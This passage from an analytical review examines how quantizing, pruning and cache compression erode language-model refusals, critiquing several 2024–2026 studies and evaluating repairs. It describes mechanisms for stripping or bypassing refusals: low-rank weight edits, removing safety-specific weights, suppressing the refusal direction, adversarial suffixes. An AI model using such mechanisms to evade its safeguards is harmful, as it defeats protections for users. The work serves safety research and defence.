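When the models had to judge whether an action was wrong without seeing any examples, performance fell by up to 40%. Adding examples to the prompt recovered part of the loss. On the census test, BASEL kept the gaps between groups close to the original model's, while the other two methods widened them noticeably. As with quantization, the choice of method mattered at least as much as whether the model was compressed.

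### Refusals can fall while quality holds

People who publish a quantized model usually check first whether it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a good result on that check can justify skipping the safety tests. The study covers 51 model-format pairs, of which six are baselines and 45 are compressed copies. Of the compressed copies, 34 use GGUF formats, from about 8 bits down to about 2, and 11 use 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. The models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families.

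Each copy answered 735 prompts that test quality and 468 that test refusal, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), truthfulness and bias. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares a model's answer with a reference answer by how similar the words are in context. Kadadekar called a copy a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality:

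| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
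| Mistral 7B | GGUF Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Both 4-bit copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B also lost refusals, but their quality collapsed too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The GGUF formats did much better down to about 4 bits. According to the automatic judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in the Q4_K_M copies, compared with up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

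Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each of the six models. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. These mixed signs are weaker evidence than they seem. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model would be equally likely to show either sign, and all six would agree in only 2 cases out of 64. But mixed signs are also common when quality and safety are linked and each correlation is calculated from only a handful of copies, as it is here. The case against relying on quality scores therefore depends on the nine copies.

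The falls in the table appear to come from searching responses for refusal phrases, a method that sometimes gave very different results from the judge. For one Mistral copy, the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Its labels did not change the category of any of the ten copies in the table. Both judges are language models and may make the same errors, but such errors are unlikely to account for a fall of 50 points.

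The difference in software is a more serious worry. The GGUF copies ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in two other programs. The baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series, so any difference between a baseline and an AWQ copy may come from the program as well as the format. If one program surrounds a request with the markers that a model saw during safety training and another omits them, refusals can fall even without rounding. The smallest Llama's quality rose by more than 8 points, which hints at an effect of the program, because rounding the weights should not make a model write much better. Running the 16-bit originals in the same programs as their AWQ and GPTQ copies would separate the effect of the program from that of the format.

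This objection doesn't apply to the two GGUF copies among the nine, but both use 3 bits or fewer. The finding that popular 4-bit formats can remove refusals while quality stays stable therefore needs replication, particularly since it comes from one independent researcher. The practical advice needs less support, because one confirmed case of stable quality and lost refusals is enough to show that a quality check can't replace a safety test.

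### A screen based on how refusals are worded

A safety-trained model tends to refuse in stock phrases, opening dozens of responses with the same few words. Kadadekar noticed that copies that had lost many refusals also worded the remaining ones less uniformly and at greater length. He turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which uses four quantities:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening;
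- the number of different openings, as a share of all refusals;
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly refusals are spread across them;
- the average length of a refusal.

For each quantity, the index takes the size of the change from the original and rescales it so that the largest change in the study is 1 and the smallest is 0. The score is a weighted sum,

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

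where φ₁ to φ₄ are the rescaled changes and each weight is proportional to how strongly that quantity correlated with lost refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, the share of different openings rose by 41, and refusals became 68 tokens longer. Its score was 0.43, in the highest of three risk bands.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen put 23 of the 45 copies in the low-risk band and flagged the other 22, including all ten in the table. Refitting the weights without each copy in turn gave the same result. With only ten cases, though, the 95% interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%, and Kadadekar chose the four quantities and the cutoff using the same data. The share of different openings alone flagged nine of the ten.

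The screen also saves little work. To compute it, a developer has to send the compressed model harmful requests and collect its refusals, at which point they can count how many refusals are missing. It could still be useful as a second signal where the counting is unreliable. Measurements inside the models were less helpful. The refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that is strongly tied to whether it refuses, stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy (cosine similarity above 0.97), including those that had largely stopped refusing.

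### Compliance or noise in small models

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested two newer small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the 16-bit originals with an 8-bit version, a 4-bit AWQ version and a version with plain 4-bit rounding. A language model judged whether the responses fulfilled harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. For the larger model, it also judged whether they went along with requests to deceive someone:

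| Format | 4B: fulfilled harmful requests | 4B: deceived | 1.7B: fulfilled harmful requests | 1.7B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 3.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 11.0% | 45.3% | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 77.6% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-4B complied with more harmful requests after plain 4-bit rounding and fewer after AWQ, but neither change exceeds the margin of error. Each figure comes from a single run on 300 prompts, so the margin for a difference between two separate samples is about 6 points. The 11-point rise in deception exceeds its margin of about 8 points. The model still followed explicit, benign instructions almost as well as before (82.3% against 83.3%), so a test of instruction following would have missed the rise in deception.

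The smaller model seems to have become much more compliant under plain 4-bit rounding, with a rise of 21 points, but 42% of its responses were incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a response as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones. When asked for an insult, for example, the model kept repeating itself about insinuations.

Since 42% of the responses were incoherent, at most 58% can have been both coherent and compliant. The original model complied with 56.7% of the requests, and nearly all of its responses were coherent, so coherent compliance rose by a few points at most and may well have fallen. At least a fifth of all the responses must have been incoherent but still judged to fulfil the request. A repetitive answer can still contain something harmful, so 58% isn't an exact limit on real compliance, but most of the apparent loss of safety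 comes from the compressed model's failure to write coherent text.

This collapse did not show up on multiple-choice tests either. The same 4-bit model lost only 4.3 points on a multiple-choice ethics test, while its score for writing working programs fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

Another 2026 study compares individual answers, which is the right approach, but measures them crudely. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sent 100 harmful prompts to six models and recorded which answers changed between refusal and compliance after compression. They quantized the models to 8 and 4 bits and also deleted the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights. These are the results for the stronger setting of each method:

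| Model | 4-bit: changed | 4-bit: refusals lost | 20% pruned: changed | 20% pruned: refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 22% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 9% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 11% | 4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their numbers don't support the word "systematically". The lost refusals are reported as whole numbers, which suggests that they are shares of all 100 prompts. If so, the remaining changes were harmful requests that the original model answered and the compressed model refused. By this count, 4-bit quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46 across the six models, while pruning removed 44 and added 40. This is close to what random disturbance would do to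 requests near the boundary between refusing and answering.

Even these counts are unreliable. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of nine expressions, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", so an answer that explains how to do something illegal and calls it illegal would count as a refusal. The models also had to stop after 64 tokens, often too few to show whether an answer would have been useful. In the study's only worked example, the quantized model that writes a phishing email is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is not among the six models in the results. The table is reasonable evidence that answers to harmful requests change often in some small models, but it can't show how many of those changes are dangerous.

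### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

In 2026, Kadadekar found 4-bit models that had lost more than half of their refusals, although 4-bit quantization had looked safe in 2024. Model size is one likely reason for the difference. Hong and colleagues tested models with 13 billion parameters, while the worst losses in Kadadekar's study are in models with 1 to 3 billion. Within the Llama 3.2 family, the 1-billion-parameter model lost about three times as many refusals as the 3-billion one. Rounding errors may cancel out better in wider layers, where each output is a sum of more terms. But size is a poor guide across families, since in Li and colleagues' tests the 2-billion-parameter Gemma changed far fewer answers than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

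"4-bit" also covers formats that behave quite differently. Q4_K_M, which is not 4-bit throughout, barely affected refusals. AWQ did badly in Kadadekar's tests, where refusals fell by 15.9 points in a Mistral 7B model. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, however, it lowered safety by only 1.7 points for Mistral 7B and 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies used AWQ on similar models, so much of the difference probably comes from the software, the calibration text or the way of counting.

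Calibration text deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hong and colleagues calibrated one of their pruning methods on samples from C4, a large collection of web pages that presumably contains few harmful requests and even fewer polite refusals. A quantizer calibrated on text without refusals is not specifically optimized to preserve a model's refusal behaviour.

The largest difference is probably in what the researchers measured. None of the eight dimensions in the 2024 study directly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The toxicity prompts come closest, and they produced the most severe failure at 3 bits. The ethics and stereotype questions mainly test what a model recognises as wrong, and the abliterated Llama shows that a model can keep this knowledge after its refusals are removed. The 2024 and 2026 findings can therefore both be right. No study has varied model size,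 format, calibration text and test one at a time, so nobody yet knows how much each contributes to the difference. Hong and colleagues published their compressed models, so someone could send plain harmful requests to the same 13-billion-parameter copies that passed in 2024.

### Large models and newer formats

None of these experiments compressed a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Kharinaev and colleagues list two 2024 studies of compressed models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues, who tested the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, found that social biases mostly stayed the same and that truthfulness fell sharply with 2-bit GPTQ. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so neither is evidence about refusals. The trend within model families suggests that large models would lose fewer refusals at 4 bits, but this extrapolates from models a tenth of the size or smaller.

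The experiments also leave out the low-precision formats that recent server chips compute with directly, such as FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4. These formats store each weight as a low-bit floating-point number, whose possible values are closer together near zero, so their rounding errors fall on different weights than in an evenly spaced format. Results for GPTQ or Q4_K_M may not apply to them, since even two 8-bit formats for the KV cache differed widely in Xu and colleagues' tests.

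Quantization-aware training is another gap, as Kharinaev and colleagues acknowledge. Refusal behaviour might survive it better than post-training quantization if the training data includes refusals, but training on only ordinary text could weaken that behaviour further.

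## Why refusals can fail while general ability holds, and how compression can spare them

A compressed model can lose refusals and keep its general ability only if refusals depend on something its other abilities hardly use. Researchers have looked for this dependence in the weights, the activations and the KV cache. The findings from all three suggest that refusals are fragile, but they explain the losses after compression less fully than some of the researchers claim.

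### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 Chat. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much to following ordinary instructions. The weights that mattered only for refusals made up about 3% of the model. Without them, the smaller version answered more than 90 of 100 harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

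That loss of ability could be larger than it looks, because guessing alone would score an average of 37.5% on the six tests, three of which offer two choices and three about four. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove almost 40% of the model's accuracy above guessing. A low-rank change weakened refusals without this loss. It altered fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each weight matrix, and the model then answered 71% of the harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

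The 3% figure is an estimate of the weights that only refusals use. Refusals also depend on many more weights that they share with other abilities. To decline a request for help with fraud, for example, a model first has to interpret the request. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing.

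Compression may damage these weights even though developers don't intend it to. Wanda, the pruning method described earlier, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. Suppose a weight of 0.3 has inputs around 2 when the model is refusing, but only around 0.01 on ordinary text. Its score is 0.6 if the developer calibrates on refusals and 0.003 if they calibrate on web pages. In the second case Wanda deletes the weight early, because it contributes almost nothing on ordinary text.

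However, refusals don't have to keep depending on the same weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety, then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples. It answered 89% of harmful requests even with 67% of all weights frozen, compared with 94% when none were. Changes to the other weights were apparently enough to bypass the frozen ones, so protecting a fixed set of weights does little to preserve refusals if the model is trained again.

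### The refusal direction after pruning and quantization

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, at one layer and one position in the prompt. Suppressing this direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

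*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) looked for this direction in compressed versions of Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct. A single direction still controlled refusals in every version. After quantization, it was almost the same as in the original model, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90.

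They attribute the better safety of quantized models to this difference. Their own results don't support that explanation well. They measured attacks only on the originals and the pruned models, so they can't show that the quantized models were safer. Among the pruned models, a larger shift in the direction often went with better safety. The table gives the success rate of adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a request to get around a refusal:

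| Model | Pruning method and calibration text | Similarity to original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 1 | 9% |
| Llama-2 7B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama-2 7B | Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama-3 8B | None | 1 | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 13% |
| Llama-3 8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 4% |

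In both model families, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, yet it left the model safer.

The low similarities may also come partly from the method of comparison. For each model, Chhabra and Khalili chose the layer and position at which the direction controlled refusals best. In most pruned models the best layer or position had changed, so they compared vectors from different places. The one pruned model in which both stayed the same had the similarity of 0.90. It remains unclear how much pruning turns the direction at a fixed layer and position.

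### Eleven models with a quantized KV cache

The KV cache study by Xu and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to explain lost refusals. For each earlier token, the cache stores a key, which helps the model decide how much attention to give that token, and a value, which is the information it then takes from it. Xu and colleagues rounded these numbers in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, which they tested on 1,894 prompts:

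- 520 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench and 320 from another called HarmBench;
- 450 requests from XSTest, of which 250 are harmless but sound dangerous;
- 541 instructions with checkable formatting rules;
- 63 prompts of their own, covering harmful requests, private information and jailbreaks.

The next table gives the share of each model's original refusals on AdvBench that turned into answers, together with the perplexity at 4 bits relative to the original:

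| Model | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | about 6,900 times |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.03 times |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 1.10 times |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 1.03 times |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 1.19 times |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 1.09 times |
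| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 1.03 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 1.12 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.02 times |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 1.10 times |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 1.02 times |

Every model failed at 2 bits, but they began to fail at very different precisions. Qwen-2.5-7B started to fail at 6 bits. It had refused 18 plainly harmful requests from the researchers' own set, but it answered 5 of them at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none of its refusals at 3 bits but nearly all of them at 2 bits. Within each family, larger models began to fail at lower precision, which supports the earlier guess that size helps down to about 3 bits.

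Any ordinary quality check, including perplexity, would have caught the worst of these failures, although Xu and colleagues describe them as silent, meaning that a developer who watches only perplexity would miss them. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose about 277-fold, from 6.52 to 1,803, and the share of formatting instructions it followed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Mistral-7B is a better example because its perplexity barely rose, but new refusals offset most of the ones it lost. No model in the table combined nearly unchanged perplexity with a large net loss of refusals. When perplexity rose by no more than 5%, the largest net loss was 3.4 percentage points, in Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits.

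Perplexity still poorly predicted which models would lose refusals. At 3 bits, it rose by 26% in Yi-1.5-9B, which lost 20.1% of its refusals, and by 140% in Yi-1.5-34B, which lost only 2.4%.

It is hard to tell what Qwen-2.5-7B's answers at 4 bits were like without reading them. According to the judge, the model refused only 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 97.2% of the harmless ones in XSTest. If the judge labelled garbled text as refusals, that would explain the second figure, but then the first should be high too. The people who checked a sample of the labels counted garbled text as refusal and still got almost the same flip rate as the judge. But the model's perplexity was near 45,000, which usually means that a model can barely produce language.

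### Signal and noise in a few directions

Xu and colleagues explain lost refusals by comparing the strength of the refusal signal with the noise from rounding. Let h be a vector of d activations, and let S be a small subspace with r dimensions that carries the refusal signal. Suppose that rounding adds random noise with variance σ² in every dimension. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the whole vector is then

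SNR_full = ‖h‖² / (d · σ²)

If h_S is the part of h that lies in S, the ratio there is

SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (r · σ²)

Dividing the ratio in S by the ratio for the whole vector cancels the noise:

SNR_S / SNR_full = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d) = α

α is the average energy (the squared size of the signal) per dimension in S, divided by the average over all dimensions. For example, suppose a vector has 1,000 dimensions, with an average signal energy of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 per dimension. Across the whole vector, the signal has 100 times the energy of the noise. If the refusal signal in S has an energy of 0.01 per dimension, α is 0.01, and the signal there is no stronger than the noise. Refusals then become unreliable, while perplexity might hardly change because it depends on the whole vector.

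The derivation is correct, but Xu and colleagues did not measure α in any model. They state that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the representation as a whole, which follows only if α lies between 0.001 and 0.01. They chose that range because it would explain their results. Refusal involves a small number of directions, but that doesn't imply a small α, because if those few directions carry a strong signal, α is above 1 and refusals are better protected than average. Measuring the energy along the refusal direction in a few models would be a straightforward test.

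Random noise also can't explain the largest losses. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of margin model as *QuantiBias*, in which a refusal with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ). Refused requests have positive margins, so this probability is always below 50%, however strong the noise. But at 2 bits, ten of the eleven models lost more than half of their refusals, and Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8%.

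Gemma's collapse is also too steep for the simplest version of the model to explain. A loss of 0.8% at 3 bits corresponds to a common margin of 2.4σ. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding step 7/3 times as large, which cuts the margin to about 1.03σ and gives a predicted loss of only 15%. At very low precision, therefore, either rounding errors must push many requests the same way, or the damaged Gemma must answer by default because it can no longer produce a refusal.

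### Outliers and the size of the rounding step

The second part of the explanation concerns the scales used in rounding. Each dimension of a key or value vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels take much larger values than the rest. Suppose that a whole layer shares one scale. The channel with the widest range R then sets the step for all of them, which at b bits is R / (2^b − 1). By the approximation given earlier, the squared step divided by 12, every channel has an average squared error of

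R² / (12 · (2^b − 1)²)

If each channel c instead has its own scale, matched to its own range R_c, its error is

R_c² / (12 · (2^b − 1)²)

The share of the error in the safety-critical channels that separate scales remove is therefore

1 − (average of R_c² over those channels) / R²

The number of bits cancels out. Suppose the widest channel has a range of 10. If the safety-critical channels have a range of 1, separate scales remove 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the error. If they have a range of 9.5, separate scales remove only 1 − 90.25/100, or about 10%.

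At 3 bits the shared step is 10/7, or 1.43. A channel with a range of 1 fits inside a single step, so rounding may turn all its values into the same number. With its own scale, the channel has a step of 0.14 and keeps most of its information. For a channel with a range of 9.5, the step only shrinks from 1.43 to 1.36. Finer scales should therefore preserve refusals that depend on channels with small ranges, but do little for refusals that depend on outliers, which need more bits.

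To find out which case applies, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time and picked the layer whose rounding flipped the most refusals. They then compared a shared scale with separate scales in that layer. In DeepSeek-7B, separate scales reduced the share of flipped refusals from 33.3% to 4.2% (an 87.5% reduction), which suggests that quiet channels were the cause. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share fell from 68.8% to 31.2% (a reduction of about 55%).

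The reductions in all eleven models were between 50% and 100%, so none was close to the 10% in the example with outliers. Even Qwen, which Xu and colleagues treat as the main case of refusals that depend on outliers, fits that description only partly. On AdvBench, rounding the 5% of its channels with the largest values flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none, so outlier channels matter more than others. But rounding the other 95% flipped 75.1% of refusals.

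Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. Gemma-2-9B's 100% reduction is based on about three flipped answers. The researchers recommend finer scales alone when the reduction is above 70%, but Qwen's was 55% on their own prompts and 74% on AdvBench.

The best support for the theory comes from a test with a different quantizer, which rotates the channels before rounding to spread each outlier over many of them. For instance, the values 10 and 0 become 7.07 and 7.07, which narrows the range the quantizer has to cover. This should help most where refusals depend on quiet channels. At 2 bits, rotation cut the share of lost refusals by 91.7 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, 32.9 in Mistral-7B and 16.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12.2 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The theory predicts this order, which a random ranking of the four models would match one time in 24.

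### What measurements inside a model can miss

In Kadadekar's comparison of 51 model-format pairs, the refusal direction stayed almost unchanged even in 4-bit copies that had largely stopped refusing. This counts against the idea that refusals fail because rounding disturbs that direction, and against checking the direction to find damaged models.

Part of the reason may be that cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose a harmful request moves the original model's activations 10 units along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the shift exceeds 6. A compressed copy whose activations move only 5 units in the same direction won't refuse, even though the cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions is 1. The damage may also be in later layers that turn the signal into words, which a comparison of directions at an earlier layer would miss.

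Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. More than half of the probes were over 95% accurate. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes was a less effective way to reduce refusals while preserving general ability than removing the weights that mattered only for refusals. Many parts of the model contain information about harm, including parts that have little to do with refusing.

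Xu and colleagues instead measured the size of the rounding error along the refusal direction. At the most sensitive layer, it was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, which fits Qwen's heavier losses. Most of that gap exists because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times Mistral's. This kind of measure looks more promising than the angle between directions, but two models are too few to show that it would find the damaged ones in a larger collection.

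### Repairing a quantized cache

Because quantization of the cache happens while the model runs, a developer can repair it without touching the weights. Xu and colleagues compared two main repairs. One keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The other gives every 64 channels their own scale. These are the results of the repair they recommend for each model, again as the share of AdvBench refusals lost:

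| Model | Cache | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | First 2 of 28 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 19.9% | 5.4% |
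| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | First 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2-bit | Scale for every 64 channels | 46.2% | 2.5% |

Choosing the wrong repair can waste effort. Finer scales left Qwen-2.5-7B at 88.2%, and protecting the first two layers left Gemma-2-9B at 79.2%. The procedure recommended the right repair for all these models, but Xu and colleagues set its thresholds using the same models. They also tried it on one model from outside the study, OLMo-2 7B, where the recommended finer scales cut the loss on 200 AdvBench requests from 58% to zero.

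Protecting layers takes more memory than Xu and colleagues report. They give overheads of 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, relative to a cache with the same number of bits throughout. These figures match the share of layers protected (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). But a 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so Qwen's repaired cache averages 4.9 bits per number, an overhead of 21%, which is still well worth accepting.

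Phi's repaired cache averages 9.1 bits, three times the size of the 3-bit one. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller and lose only 0.6% of refusals. The paper also suggests keeping the keys at 16 bits and rounding only the values to 4. This avoids most of the damage, since rounding the keys loses 92.2% of refusals in Qwen and rounding only the values loses 0.6%. But it averages 10 bits, so it is also larger than the 8-bit cache.

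Finer scales take less extra memory. If each scale takes 16 bits, storing one for every 64 numbers adds a quarter of a bit per number, which is about 6% of a 4-bit cache and 12% of a 2-bit one. The researchers report an increase of about 3%. They also report that either repair causes a slowdown of less than 1% and that choosing one takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

Protecting more layers doesn't always help. On AdvBench, Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals with three protected layers and 5.8% with four. Xu and colleagues suspect that the jump in precision between a protected layer and its neighbour does some harm. Developers therefore have to test the repaired model as well.

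Some existing quantizers already include part of the remedy. KIVI, a widely used one, gives each key channel its own scale. It reduced Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 13.8% at 4 bits and Gemma's from 91.8% to 2.9% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's loss at 2 bits fell only from 85.3% to 66.4%, although the test with separate scales had suggested a large benefit. That test seems better at indicating whether finer scales help than how much they help.

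The simplest repair changes only the prompt. Xu and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B then lost 0.6% of its refusals instead of 15.2%. The percentages imply that the original Mistral refused about 512 of the 520 requests with this instruction, up from 328 without it. The instruction therefore probably widened the margins of its refusals. It also reduced losses in eight of the nine models tested at 3 bits. At 2 bits it increased losses in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where they rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

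### Sparing refusals when pruning the weights

For a pruned model, the simplest precaution is to use refusals as calibration text. Chhabra and Khalili tested this on models with half of their weights removed. When the calibration text consisted of refusals, adversarial suffixes succeeded about half as often against Llama-2 and less than a third as often against Llama-3. Average accuracy on five general tests was slightly lower, at 59.5% instead of 61.2% for Llama-2 and 61.4% instead of 61.7% for Llama-3.

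The calibration refusals and the test requests both came from AdvBench, so the method may protect less well against kinds of harm that AdvBench does not cover. Calibrating on a mixture of ordinary text and refusals on many subjects would be sensible, but these experiments compare only the two extremes.

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair for already-pruned models. It slightly strengthens the part of one layer's output that lies along the original model's refusal direction. The repair needs no training and changed accuracy by at most 2 points on any test. However, it loses some compression, because the changed weight matrices no longer contain the zeros that pruning created.

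The benefit is harder to judge. The largest relative reduction in attack success was 41%, for adversarial suffixes against Llama-2 pruned on ordinary instructions, where the success rate fell from 24% to about 14%. One attack became slightly more successful. Some of the reported changes are also impossible on 100 prompts. An attack that worked on 1% of requests against a pruned Llama-3 supposedly became 18.4% less successful, but a single successful attack can only remain or disappear. Unless those figures come from additional runs, the table is unreliable.

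Pruning might even improve safety if it removes weights that work against refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by deleting the weights that mattered least for refusing. Llama-2 then became slightly more resistant to an attack that manipulates the model's word selection, while its general accuracy stayed above 50%. Deleting even 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and made the model less safe.

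Results against adversarial suffixes were inconsistent. Wei and colleagues had prepared the suffixes in advance to save computing time, and suggest that they may not transfer well to the pruned model. An attacker who searched for new suffixes could do better, so the evidence that such pruning adds protection is weak. The pruning is more useful for finding weights that developers can remove without making refusals less reliable.

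### Building safety into quantization or training

A developer can also ask the quantizer itself to preserve refusals. Adding a second set of inputs X_s, taken from harmful requests and their refusals, to GPTQ's usual calibration text X changes its problem to

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖² + λ · ‖WX_s − ŴX_s‖²

where Ŵ stands for the rounded weights and λ sets the importance of the refusals. Suppose that rounding a weight up causes an error of 1 on ordinary text and 9 on refusals, while rounding it down causes errors of 2 and 1. A quantizer that considers only ordinary text rounds up. With λ = 1 the totals are 10 and 3, so it rounds down and accepts a slightly larger error on ordinary text. The compressed model takes up no more space than before, and the extra cost is limited to the time spent on quantization.

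A contrastive alignment loss is also meant to preserve refusals during quantization. It rewards the quantized model when its final outputs are close to those of the safety-trained original and penalises it when they resemble those of the version from before safety training. Those two versions often agree on ordinary text, so the loss mainly affects answers that safety training changed. It requires access to both versions, which developers of open models do not always publish.

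Further training can patch a quantized model whose safety has already been damaged. Xu and colleagues cite *Q-resafe*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that reported consistent losses of safety across 66 quantized models and proposed such a patch. A patch can correct errors in the weights whatever caused them, but it needs suitable examples and more computing time than a change of scale. The patched weights must also stay on the quantizer's grid of allowed values, or some of the savings from quantization are lost.

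All these methods address one compressed copy at a time. Noise-tolerant safety training instead prepares the original model by adding random noise to its activations while it learns to refuse. A refusal with a margin equal to the typical size of the noise flips 16% of the time, and if training doubles the margin, that falls to 2.3%. The benefit could extend to every activation approximation, which is any shortcut, such as a quantized KV cache, that alters a model's intermediate values while it runs.

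Usually only the original developer has the data and computing power for this. Wider margins may also make a model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the developer has to train on those harmless requests too. Tolerance to random noise may not help much at very low precision, because the errors in the 2-bit results do not behave like random noise.

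## Distillation: small models trained to imitate large ones

A quantized or pruned model starts with the original model's refusal behavior and may lose some of it. A distilled student has its own weights and learns about the teacher only from the chosen examples, so if these contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training directly teaches it to refuse them. For example, a student that starts from random weights and is trained on a teacher's answers to cooking and programming questions may learn to write good recipes, but its training data doesn't include the teacher's response to a request for help building a bomb.

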